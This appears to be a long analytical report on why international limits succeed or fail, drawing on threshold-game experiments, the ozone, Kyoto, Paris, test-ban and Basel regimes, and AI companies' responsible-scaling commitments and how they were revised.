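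widest range at which restraint is stable = loss per player ÷ cost per unit = 30 ÷ 1 = 30

| Where the threshold may lie | Value to the giver of the last unit needed for full safety | Is full safety stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 30 | Yes, at 5 units each |
| 40 to 60 | 1.5 | Yes, at 6 units each |
| 35 to 65 | 1 | Only just, at 6.5 units each |
| 0 to 100 | 0.3 | No |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss does much less damage. If the loss could be anything from 20 to 40, the average would still be 30, so players who go by the average would choose as before.

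### What people did in the laboratory

In the best-known early experiment, by Milinski and colleagues in 2008, six players each received €40. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats part of the experiment, describes the rules. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version.

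Most groups missed the target, and even at a 90% risk only about half reached it. The failures at lower risk are less worrying because missing the target could leave players better off. At a 10% risk, a player who gave nothing could expect to keep €36, while a player who gave a fair share of €20 was left with €20.

At a 90% risk, a player who gave nothing kept an average of only €4, so the failures need another explanation. Barrett points out that the players couldn't talk to each other or make an agreement. He calculates that a treaty among all six would have held. If one player left, the other five would do best to give €84 between them, leaving the outsider to supply the missing €36 or face the risk. Either way, the outsider would end up with about €4, compared with €20 inside the treaty.

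Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, then let players communicate, but only through numbers. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost money (€15 in the basic version). Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding.

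When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups reached it. Ten of the 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded. In each of the two groups that failed, one player gave far less than promised.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that disaster was certain, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80%. A spinning wheel on the computer then picked the threshold, and all four lost.

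The 2014 study tested five levels of uncertainty, with 100 students at each. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges exactly match those from 2012, so the two studies probably share those groups. With these payoffs, the dividing line falls at a range of 15.8 chips.

| Threshold | Groups that removed all risk | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
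| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The outcome changed where the theory predicted. Even the six groups that fell short in the 145–155 version had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, while every group in the 140–160 version suffered it. Honesty declined more gradually, and about half of the players still kept their word when the uncertainty was wide enough to doom the group.

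Ten groups per version is a small sample, and students playing once for about the price of a meal may behave differently from governments. But cooperating was in some ways easier in the game than in real negotiations. All players were equally rich, faced the same loss, knew the odds, and could see afterwards who had given what. Nobody knows the odds with AI, and *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports mixed evidence on whether that makes cooperation harder. Some studies find that groups do better when they know the probabilities, and others find no significant difference.

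Barrett and Dannenberg apply their result to the climate boundary, using the 2009 range of 350 to 550 ppm of CO2 for the danger to the ice sheets. In their model, countries can agree that 350 ppm would be best for everyone and still propose a laxer target, pledge too little to meet it, deliver less than they pledged, and end up above 550 ppm. The boundary's margin of safety marks a prudent place to stop, but no country has a selfish reason to stop there.

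### Do pledges and peer pressure help?

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries choose their own targets and then review each other's progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this idea with 195 students in groups of five. Each group set a target, and its players made pledges and then contributed chips in two stages. Each player stood to lose €20 if the group contributed too little, and the threshold lay somewhere between 50 and 100 chips. In three of the four versions, players also graded each other on the German school scale of 1 to 6, but the grades did not affect anyone's pay.

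Grading led players to pledge more in all three versions and to set clearly higher targets in two of them. Contributions rose most, by 19%, when the grades came at the end, which cut the average chance of disaster from 84% to 62%. That would be a worthwhile gain, but with about ten groups per version it could easily be due to chance.

Players noticed broken promises. Those who had pledged a lot tended to get worse grades at the end of the game, because many of them broke their pledges. Similarly, a company that announces a strict limit may invite more criticism than one that announces nothing, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

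In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) found much the same pattern that Downs and colleagues had described in treaties. They had 371 people in Singapore play in groups of three. Each player chose to produce between 0 and 40 units, and higher total output made it more likely that a player would lose the round's earnings. The best level for the group was 19.2 units each, while selfish players would choose 25.8.

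Without any agreement, players produced 23.5 units on average. When they could make pledges, they kept to them 90% of the time and produced 23.6. The average pledge was 25.4, so most players had promised to stay below a level they were unlikely to reach. Only a third of the pledges were below what the player had been producing.

Adding fines raised compliance to 98% but left output at 24.0, no lower than before. Players could avoid the fines by pledging little or by staying out of the agreement. Sanctions therefore don't fix a system in which the parties set their own limits and can decline to join. For example, an AI company could promise never to train a model a hundred times larger than its last one, and agree to a huge fine for breaking that promise, without changing its plans.

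### When breaking the limit wins a race

A country that burns more coal than it promised saves money while harming its neighbours. An AI company that breaks a limit saves money too, but it may also pull ahead of its rivals. That lead becomes more valuable as more rivals keep to the limit.

In the game with a known threshold of 50, a player who cheats saves 5 but loses 30. If cheating also gives that player a lead worth more than 25, the player is better off cheating, and restraint is no longer stable even though everyone knows exactly where the disaster begins.

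*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first AI, which the paper assumes will be extremely powerful. Each team has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. The danger can rise with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially when taking risks contributes more to winning than skill does.

*Racing to the precipice* concludes that danger also increases when the teams know more about each other. A leader that learns a rival is close behind may cut safety further to stay in front. This complicates the case for openness made by Chayes and Chayes, who want states to be able to see whether others are complying, partly because cheating is less attractive when it is likely to be discovered. But competitors can also use figures such as OpenAI's published losses to see how far behind they are. A limit might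 work better if inspectors could confirm that each company was below it without revealing by how much.

The model depends heavily on how much a company gains by being first. If several companies could reach similar abilities within months of each other, and customers could easily switch between them, a short lead would be worth less and keeping to a limit would be easier.

A company's incentive to race also depends on whether its lead would survive the disaster. A company that expects AI to cause large job losses can still profit from being ahead, but one that expects AI to kill everyone cannot, unless it believes its own AI would be safer than a rival's. That belief can make racing look responsible, and a company that thinks breaking a limit protects the world has little reason to keep to the limit.

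People who consider extinction a real possibility could reply that the stakes are high enough to overcome the uncertainty. The arithmetic partly supports them. When the threshold may lie anywhere from 0 to 100, restraint becomes stable once each player stands to lose at least 100 instead of 30. Barrett discusses an extreme version, based on work by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which the possible loss has no upper bound. Every country would then want to cut emissions as fast as it could, whatever the others did.

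But this requires all the players to believe in the larger loss. The players in the experiments did, because the instructions told them what they stood to lose. AI companies and governments disagree about how bad the worst outcome would be, and a single developer who puts the loss at 30 would still have a reason to go ahead.

The small number of leading AI companies may help a limit hold. In Barrett's model, an agreement between up to three countries can achieve full cooperation even without the threat of a catastrophe. But the model doesn't include a race, and a fourth company could undermine a deal among three by catching up while they waited.

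### Can an arbitrary number hold?

Even if nobody can say where AI becomes dangerous, companies or governments could agree on a number and treat it as the limit. They might settle on a figure such as 10²⁶ FLOP simply because each expected the others to stop there.

A company that trains above such a limit while others keep to it gets a better model, so the limit would be tempting to break, unlike the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Companies can agree on what the limit should be, but each still needs a reason to keep to it.

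The 2012 experiments support this. When the threshold was known, 83% of players in the basic version proposed exactly 150 chips, and the most common contribution was 15, an equal share. When the threshold was uncertain, 200 was an equally obvious number and would have removed all risk, but only 29% proposed it. Questionnaire answers suggest that others thought a lower figure would look more credible. The average proposal was 166, the pledges added up to about 158, and the groups gave 77.

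A number that the whole group formally adopts might influence people more than individual proposals do. Del Ponte and colleagues review two experiments that come closer to testing this. In Dannenberg (2016), the experimenters chose a common commitment that took effect only if every player joined, and it did not raise contributions. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) found that people gave more when one commitment applied to everyone than when each person chose their own. However, their experiment had no group without commitments, and some versions fully enforced the commitments. A common number therefore seems more effective than individual pledges, but there is little evidence that it can restrain anyone without enforcement.

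Barrett and Dannenberg suspect that climate negotiators wanted science to set their threshold because a politically chosen one would not be credible. Parties that believe a threshold marks a real danger have a reason to stop before it, but they lose that reason if they learn that politicians chose it for convenience. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups cooperate less when a threshold is uncertain than when it is known, but more than when there is no threshold. An AI limit based on an honest but wide estimate of where the danger begins might therefore encourage some restraint, though probably less than its supporters hope.

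The parties could also attach a penalty to an arbitrary number by agreeing that the first breach would end the deal. Suppose the players repeat the game with the uncertain threshold, and each gives 10 units every round. A player who gives nothing saves 10 and takes on an extra 10% chance of losing 30, for an expected gain of 7. If the other nine respond by giving nothing in the next round, everyone loses 30 in that round instead of giving 10, so the cheat is 20 worse off. One round of retaliation therefore outweighs the gain, unless the cheat has also won a valuable lead.

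Carrying out the threat would also leave the nine others 20 worse off, so after a breach they would be tempted to forgive the cheat and carry on. Barrett considers penalties of this kind generally weak for that reason. The threat also requires a next round, and there may not be one if the first serious breach leads to an irreversible disaster. It is therefore better suited to harms that build up slowly, such as job losses, than to a sudden loss of control.

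For those slower harms, a precise limit is useful even if the number is arbitrary, because an auditor with access to the training records could show that a company had broken a promise to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP. If companies had only promised to be "careful", each could claim to have kept its word, and the others would not know when to retaliate.

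## Which international limits have held, and what held them?

Treaties seldom carry strong penalties, and most of the treaties researchers have studied outside trade and finance had no measurable effect. A few international limits have held anyway. Countries have almost stopped making the chemicals that destroy ozone, the five oldest nuclear powers have carried out no confirmed nuclear test since 1996, and more than 100 countries have adopted bank capital rules that have no legal force of their own.

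### What 224 studies found

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, which combines decades of research on whether treaties work. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine their results, Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

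The studies measured everything from trade flows to child labour, so the team put their results on a common scale:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error of the estimate

If a study finds that a treaty cut emissions by 6%, with a standard error of 2%, the Z-score is 3 (6 divided by 2). Researchers usually treat a result with a Z-score above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance.

Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect on average, and a few may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with a decrease. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign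 human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing little will happen if they ignore them.

The team also compared treaties with and without four features: a complaints procedure, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. The team defines "enforcement" narrowly, as a specific consequence that a court, committee or other authority can impose, such as a fine or expulsion. The plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had also listed "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement. The finding therefore applies to sanctions and provides little evidence about informal pressure or suppliers who refuse to sell to a rule-breaker.

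Trade treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement clause. A likely reason is that a country raising its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, even without a court.

The study cannot show that penalties cause compliance, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, as Downs and colleagues would expect. The bias could also run the other way if negotiators add penalties where cheating is most tempting. Failing to find an effect doesn't prove that there is none, and Z mixes the size of an effect with the precision of the measurement, so a large effect in a small, noisy study can score lower than a trivial one in a big study. The 53 treaties are also a tiny sample of the more than 250,000 that exist. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties without enforcement, outside trade and finance, are unlikely to be worth the effort.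 The average result is a good reason to be sceptical about a new treaty, but it can't settle whether a particular one will work.

Individual cases differ a great deal:

| Limit | Who can check it | Consequence of a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol: phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals | Countries report their figures; scientists measure the air | Possible loss of treaty privileges; trade bans for countries outside | Almost complete phase-out |
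| Kyoto Protocol: national emissions limits, 2008–2012 | International experts review national reports | A smaller allowance in the next period | Those who stayed complied; Canada left |
| Paris Agreement: warming well below 2°C, ideally 1.5°C | International experts review national reports | None; a committee offers help | The world will pass 1.5°C |
| Test-ban treaty: no nuclear explosions | A global network of sensors | None until the treaty is in force | About ten tests since 1996, all by countries that never signed |
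| Basel standards: minimum capital for banks | National supervisors, with reviews by other countries | None from the committee that writes them | Wide adoption, with exceptions |

### Ozone: trade bans, money and substitutes

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries agreed that by 1999 they would halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in fridges and spray cans. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, from 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. The protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*.

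The Montreal Protocol's first limit, a 50% cut in CFC use, was a compromise, although people often cite the treaty as a case of governments doing what scientists told them. American negotiators had wanted a cut of about 95%, and the European Community had preferred little more than a freeze. The limit was well short of a safe level, because halving CFC use would not have let the ozone layer recover. Scientists did raise the alarm, but findings from the research flights that tied CFCs firmly to the Antarctic ozone hole came out two weeks after governments had signed.

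Governments had other reasons to join the protocol and stay in it. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside it, and soon could not sell to them either, so countries that stayed out lost more suppliers and customers as membership grew. From 1991, rich countries paid into a fund that covered poorer countries' extra costs of complying. China joined that year and India the next, after both had held out for financial help.

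Limiting CFCs was also cheap. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986 and later sold substitutes. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and gain it about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country made cuts. On those figures, the United States needed no foreign threat to make it comply.

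The Montreal Protocol has a procedure for members that fall short. It starts with advice and money and can end with the loss of treaty privileges, including trade. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline, the other members restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals and offered aid for closing the factories that made them. Russia ended production in 2000.

In 2018, atmospheric scientists revealed a later breach that no one had reported. Emissions of CFC-11, which should have been falling steadily, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. China had signed the protocol and had its own laws against CFC-11, but neither had stopped the factories before outside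 researchers produced evidence of the emissions.

### Kyoto: a penalty with an exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave each industrialised member an emissions limit for 2008 to 2012. Unlike most environmental treaties, it came with a fixed penalty:

deduction from the next period's allowance = 1.3 × excess emissions

A country that was allowed 100 million tonnes and emitted 120 million would lose 26 million tonnes from its next allowance. It would also have to draw up a plan for getting back within its limit and could not sell emissions credits in the meantime.

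Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17% above it. The government estimated that buying enough credits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. In December 2011 it gave notice that it would leave, which the protocol allowed any member to do with a year's warning. The withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the first commitment period ended, so Canada avoided the penalty for missing its target.

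The penalty would have been weak even if no country could leave, because it applied only to the next period's allowance, and each country had to agree to that allowance first. A government that expected a deduction could insist on a larger allowance to make up for it, or refuse to take on a new limit. Japan and Russia did refuse, though for other reasons.

Igor Shishlov and two colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part fully in the protocol had met their first targets, nine of them by using credits from elsewhere. Much of the overall reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former communist countries, which had happened before anyone signed. The United States never ratified the protocol, China and India had no limits under it, and the world's CO2 emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Countries kept to the limit when it was easy and otherwise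 stayed out or left, which is close to what Downs and colleagues would predict.

The Kyoto Protocol's compliance mechanism finished its work in 2025, according to the UNFCCC's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025).

### Paris: no penalty, and a limit the world will miss

The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement dropped penalties. Countries set their own targets, and a committee deals with those that fail to submit plans or reports. The committee describes itself as "non-adversarial and non-punitive" in UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), and its rules do not let it judge whether a country's target is good enough.

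In 2025 the committee opened 208 cases, because most countries had missed the deadline for new climate plans and many had not sent in their first progress reports. It wrote letters, sent reminders and offered consultations. By March 2026, 75 more plans had arrived than in early October, but the annual UN climate summit had taken place in between, so the letters were unlikely to be the only cause. In July, 45 countries still had no new plan. Twelve had ignored repeated questions about why, and the committee's members could not agree on whether to name them publicly, according to Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). By 9 November, 163 countries had submitted plans, according to a draft decision for the next summit, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026).

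Submitting a climate plan is easier than keeping warming within the limit. *U.N. admits exceeding 1.5-degree-Celsius global warming target is 'unavoidable'* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 the UN Environment Programme acknowledged that exceeding 1.5°C of warming is "unavoidable" and will probably happen within a few years. Even in the most optimistic scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8°C around the middle of the century. Current policies lead to 2.6°C by 2100, according to *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says* (PBS News, 2026). UN officials now want countries to keep the overshoot small and then bring the temperature back down, partly by removing CO2 from the air.

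Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects warming of 2.7°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet all their targets for 2030 and 2035. This suggests that governments, taken together, are doing roughly what they promised for the next decade, but that their promises fall far short of the limit. A penalty for missing national targets would lower the projection by about 0.1°C. To lower it further, the penalty would also have to apply to governments that set weak targets, and a country that objected could leave the Paris Agreement. The United States left in January 2026 without facing a penalty.

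The agreement may still have helped. The draft summit decision credits it with lowering expected warming from 4°C or more, on some earlier projections, to about 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans. Solar panels and batteries became much cheaper over the same years, and nobody has cleanly separated their effect from the treaty's. Climate Action Tracker also finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years.

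### A test ban that most countries observe before it is law

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) sets the simplest limit of the five, zero nuclear explosions. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, but it can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States, China, India and North Korea, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga has decided to ratify (CTBTO, *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, 2026), but it is not one of the 44, so its decision does not bring the treaty closer to entering into force.

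Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. Since then, India, Pakistan and North Korea have carried out about ten in total, the last in 2017. None of the three has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a blog post from an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, concludes that every signatory is complying with the treaty, even though it has never taken legal effect. This fits the 2022 review's finding that treaties had their largest effects around the time of signing and no measurable further effect when they came into force.

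More than 300 stations around the world monitor for shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles. They picked up all six North Korean tests. The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, roughly a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb, anywhere on Earth, and it often detects smaller ones. A tiny explosion in a sealed chamber might still escape detection, and on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

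Detection only partly explains why the pause in nuclear testing has held, since the United States, Russia and China could each test openly and veto any UN sanctions. All three have gained from the pause. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests and now checks its weapons with supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. China carried out about 45, so its designers would probably learn more from a new round of testing than American designers would. The American government gave up little by stopping, and it kept others from catching up. If it resumed testing, its rivals would have an excuse to do the same.

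The UN Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, but North Korea tested five more times. The sanctions may have slowed its weapons programme, but they did not make it keep to the limit. The countries that held back did so even though nobody could punish them for testing.

The large powers' restraint now looks less secure. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing late in 2025. President Trump accused Russia and China of already conducting tests, which both deny. His energy secretary then said that the American tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions. At the end of August 2026, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was still warning that a resumption could set off reciprocal tests and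 an arms race. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring network, and without good data, accusations of secret tests will be harder to refute.

### Basel: rules without a treaty

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and financial supervisors that meets in Switzerland, has no power to make law. In 1988 it agreed that international banks should hold enough capital, mainly their shareholders' money, to absorb losses on their loans:

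capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

The weights reflected how risky the committee considered each type of asset. A loan to a company counted in full, a mortgage counted at half its value, and a loan to a rich country's government did not count. A bank with €100 million in company loans therefore needed €8 million of capital, while one with €100 million in mortgages needed €4 million.

Officials chose 8% because most large banks could reach it within a few years and because a shared minimum would stop countries from attracting business with laxer rules. They did not derive the figure from a study of when banks fail. The United States and Britain started the process by agreeing on a common standard in 1987. Japan's banks held less capital, but Japan had a strong reason to join a wider deal because London and New York might apply the standard to foreign banks. Countries that had no say in the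 rules then adopted them too, because a bank that fell short could expect to pay more for loans and have trouble opening branches abroad.

The committee reviews its members' laws and publishes the results. In 2014 it graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, partly because EU rules treated loans to small businesses leniently. The EU faced no penalty and kept most of the rules the committee had criticized.

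Adopting the rules also did not ensure safety. In July 2007 the British bank Northern Rock, which comfortably met its capital requirement, announced a higher dividend because new Basel rules gave its mortgages a lower risk weight. Seven weeks later, customers queued to withdraw their money. The bank had relied on short-term borrowing that it could no longer get, a danger that the capital ratio didn't measure. After the financial crisis, the committee required more and better capital and added rules on short-term funding.

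Competition has since weakened the stricter rules. The EU twice postponed new requirements for banks' trading business, most recently to 2027, because the United States had not yet introduced its own and European banks would have been at a disadvantage. The market pressure that helps sustain a standard while rivals follow it weakens the standard when one large country delays.

### What worked where nobody could impose a penalty

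The most consistent difference between the limits that held and those that didn't is how easy they were to follow. Replacing CFCs cost little, and the United States could do without nuclear tests. Large banks had to raise capital, but they gained easier access to foreign markets. Cutting out fossil fuels has been much more expensive, and most of the benefit goes to people in other countries or later generations. Five famous cases cannot show that ease of compliance matters most, since the successes had several advantages at once. But Kyoto's record also suggests that it matters, because countries under the same rule and penalty behaved differently depending on how demanding the limit was for them.

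Detection seems necessary, or nearly so, but it clearly isn't enough. Canada's own published figures showed that its emissions were far over its limit, and everyone can read the CO2 concentration in the air. Detection helps most when a country already has an interest in restraint and mainly fears that others are cheating. It also helps when the measurement doesn't depend on the party being measured. Air samples exposed the CFC-11 factories and seismic stations recorded North Korea's tests, whereas the Paris Agreement depends largely on governments' own reports.

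Having few parties involved also helped. A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the first Basel agreement came from about a dozen countries. By contrast, emissions come from every country and from billions of people. The 2022 review found that treaties did better when fewer countries negotiated them, and best with fewer than about five. Poirier suggests that small groups may be more like-minded or feel more accountable. Another explanation is that a bigger group has to weaken its text until everyone can accept it, in which case a small group gets a stronger limit that binds fewer countries.

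International limits that carry little or no penalty for states can still be backed by penalties on companies under national law. The Basel Committee can't fine a bank, but national supervisors can, and they can also stop it from paying dividends or take away its licence. Similarly, American prosecutors sent CFC smugglers to prison in the 1990s under domestic law. In both cases, the penalties applied to the businesses whose behaviour had to change. A government still has to want the rule enough to pass it and keep it.

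### How a court can give a limit legal force

Courts can also turn an international limit into a duty, even when the treaty containing it has no penalty. On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, issued an opinion on what states must do about climate change. The General Assembly had asked for it after a campaign by the Pacific island nation of Vanuatu, which took up an idea from law students.

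The judges of the International Court of Justice unanimously treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal countries had agreed on under the Paris Agreement, and noted that even this much warming is not safe (IISD, *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action*, 2025). They also found that states must prevent significant harm to the climate and can be legally responsible if they fail to (IISD, *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States' Climate Obligations*, 2025). Those harmed may be entitled to reparations (Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere, *ICJ*, 2025).

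The 1.5°C limit became law in stages. The Paris Agreement first named it as an aim, alongside a firmer goal of staying well below 2°C. At the UN's request, scientists then compared the two and found much worse effects at 2°C. Governments responded by giving 1.5°C more weight in their decisions at later summits, and the court relied on those decisions. Scientists gave the reasons for preferring 1.5°C, but it gained legal weight because states repeatedly endorsed it. No government has agreed to the 350 ppm boundary in that way, so a court would have much less basis for treating it as law.

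The duty to prevent harm comes partly from general international law, which applies to every state whether or not it has joined a climate treaty. Canada avoided Kyoto's penalty by withdrawing, but leaving Paris does not release the United States from this duty. But the duty is to make a serious effort, so a state does not automatically break the law when the world passes 1.5°C. A claimant would have to show that a particular government had done too little.

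The opinion is not binding, though AFP expected it to have major consequences in courts around the world (*Key points from the ICJ's historic climate decision*, 2025). According to Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026), some national courts have already cited it, including one that found the Dutch government was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. A national court can order its own government to act, which the ICJ could not do in an advisory opinion.

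In May 2026, the General Assembly backed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions (allAfrica, 2026). The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia voted against it. The vote had no immediate practical effect. The main weakness of this route is that courts may lack jurisdiction over large emitters. The ICJ can hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. Dutch judges can hold the Dutch government to a climate duty, but they have no power over the larger emitters that voted against the opinion.

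## What have AI companies done on reaching limits they set themselves?

Leading AI companies have added safeguards when their models came close to thresholds in their own safety policies, but they have also weakened their promises to stop. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It had already removed from its policy an unconditional promise to hold back until the risks were acceptable.

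### How a company's own limit works

In a safety framework, a company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for it, and promises certain safeguards if a model has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. For models past that threshold, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model.

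This is a trigger threshold, but early frameworks also had a cap. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could not deploy a model that had crossed a threshold until the required safeguards were in place.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The practice spread in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks by February 2025 and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but the commitments included no penalties for breaking these promises. Four more companies signed later.

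Compliance was uneven. Elon Musk's xAI met the February deadline with a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a final version within three months but took six, and released its Grok 4 model in the meantime. In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the promises in the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then against standards from other high-risk industries, and gave the frameworks between 8% and 35%. They did not grade whether companies kept those promises.

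Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own limits and admitted several lapses, listed in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques could have made a model look safer than it was. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

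### When models neared the weapons thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the weapons threshold. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent. Neither company had proof that its model was dangerous enough to require the safeguards.

Anthropic sells one of its models in two forms, and only vetted customers get direct access to the less restricted one, Claude Mythos 5.1. In its safety report on that model, *System Card* (2026), the company concedes that the filters on the public version will block some harmless requests.

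Eight days before releasing Opus 4, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees were capable of stealing one. This argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if the company had made it long before the standard applied.

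### Revising the limit before reaching it

Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or dramatically speed up AI progress |
| March 2025 | Splits this into two thresholds |
| February 2026 | Rewrites the policy and separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
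| April 2026 | Specifies that AI must double the pace of progress in capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 2026 | Excludes the case in which AI speeds up research but overall progress stays level or slows for other reasons |

The 2024 wording comes from ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic has since dropped the threshold for entry-level work. The new threshold, which is far more demanding, is AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

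Anthropic described the April change as a clarification, with good reason, because doubling the work put into research does not necessarily double the results. It defended the July change by arguing that a steady pace may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. Both changes still made the threshold harder to reach.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy mattered more. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's 2024 announcement, had called it a "core commitment" not to train or deploy models without measures that kept risks acceptable. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had passed the research threshold, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Two weeks later, the company replaced the policy, and it now recommends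 strict safeguards for the whole industry but says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. This is the race problem from game theory. But Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It gave up its promise to pause because it expected that keeping it would eventually put the company at too great a disadvantage.

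### Clauses about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The same revision dropped persuasion from the dangers that the framework tracks.

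Anthropic's clauses, in the version of July 2026, mostly work in the other direction and require more caution in certain circumstances:

- If Anthropic has a model past its research threshold, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it loses its lead.
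- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their precautions, and delay its own work until it does.
- If one rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything.

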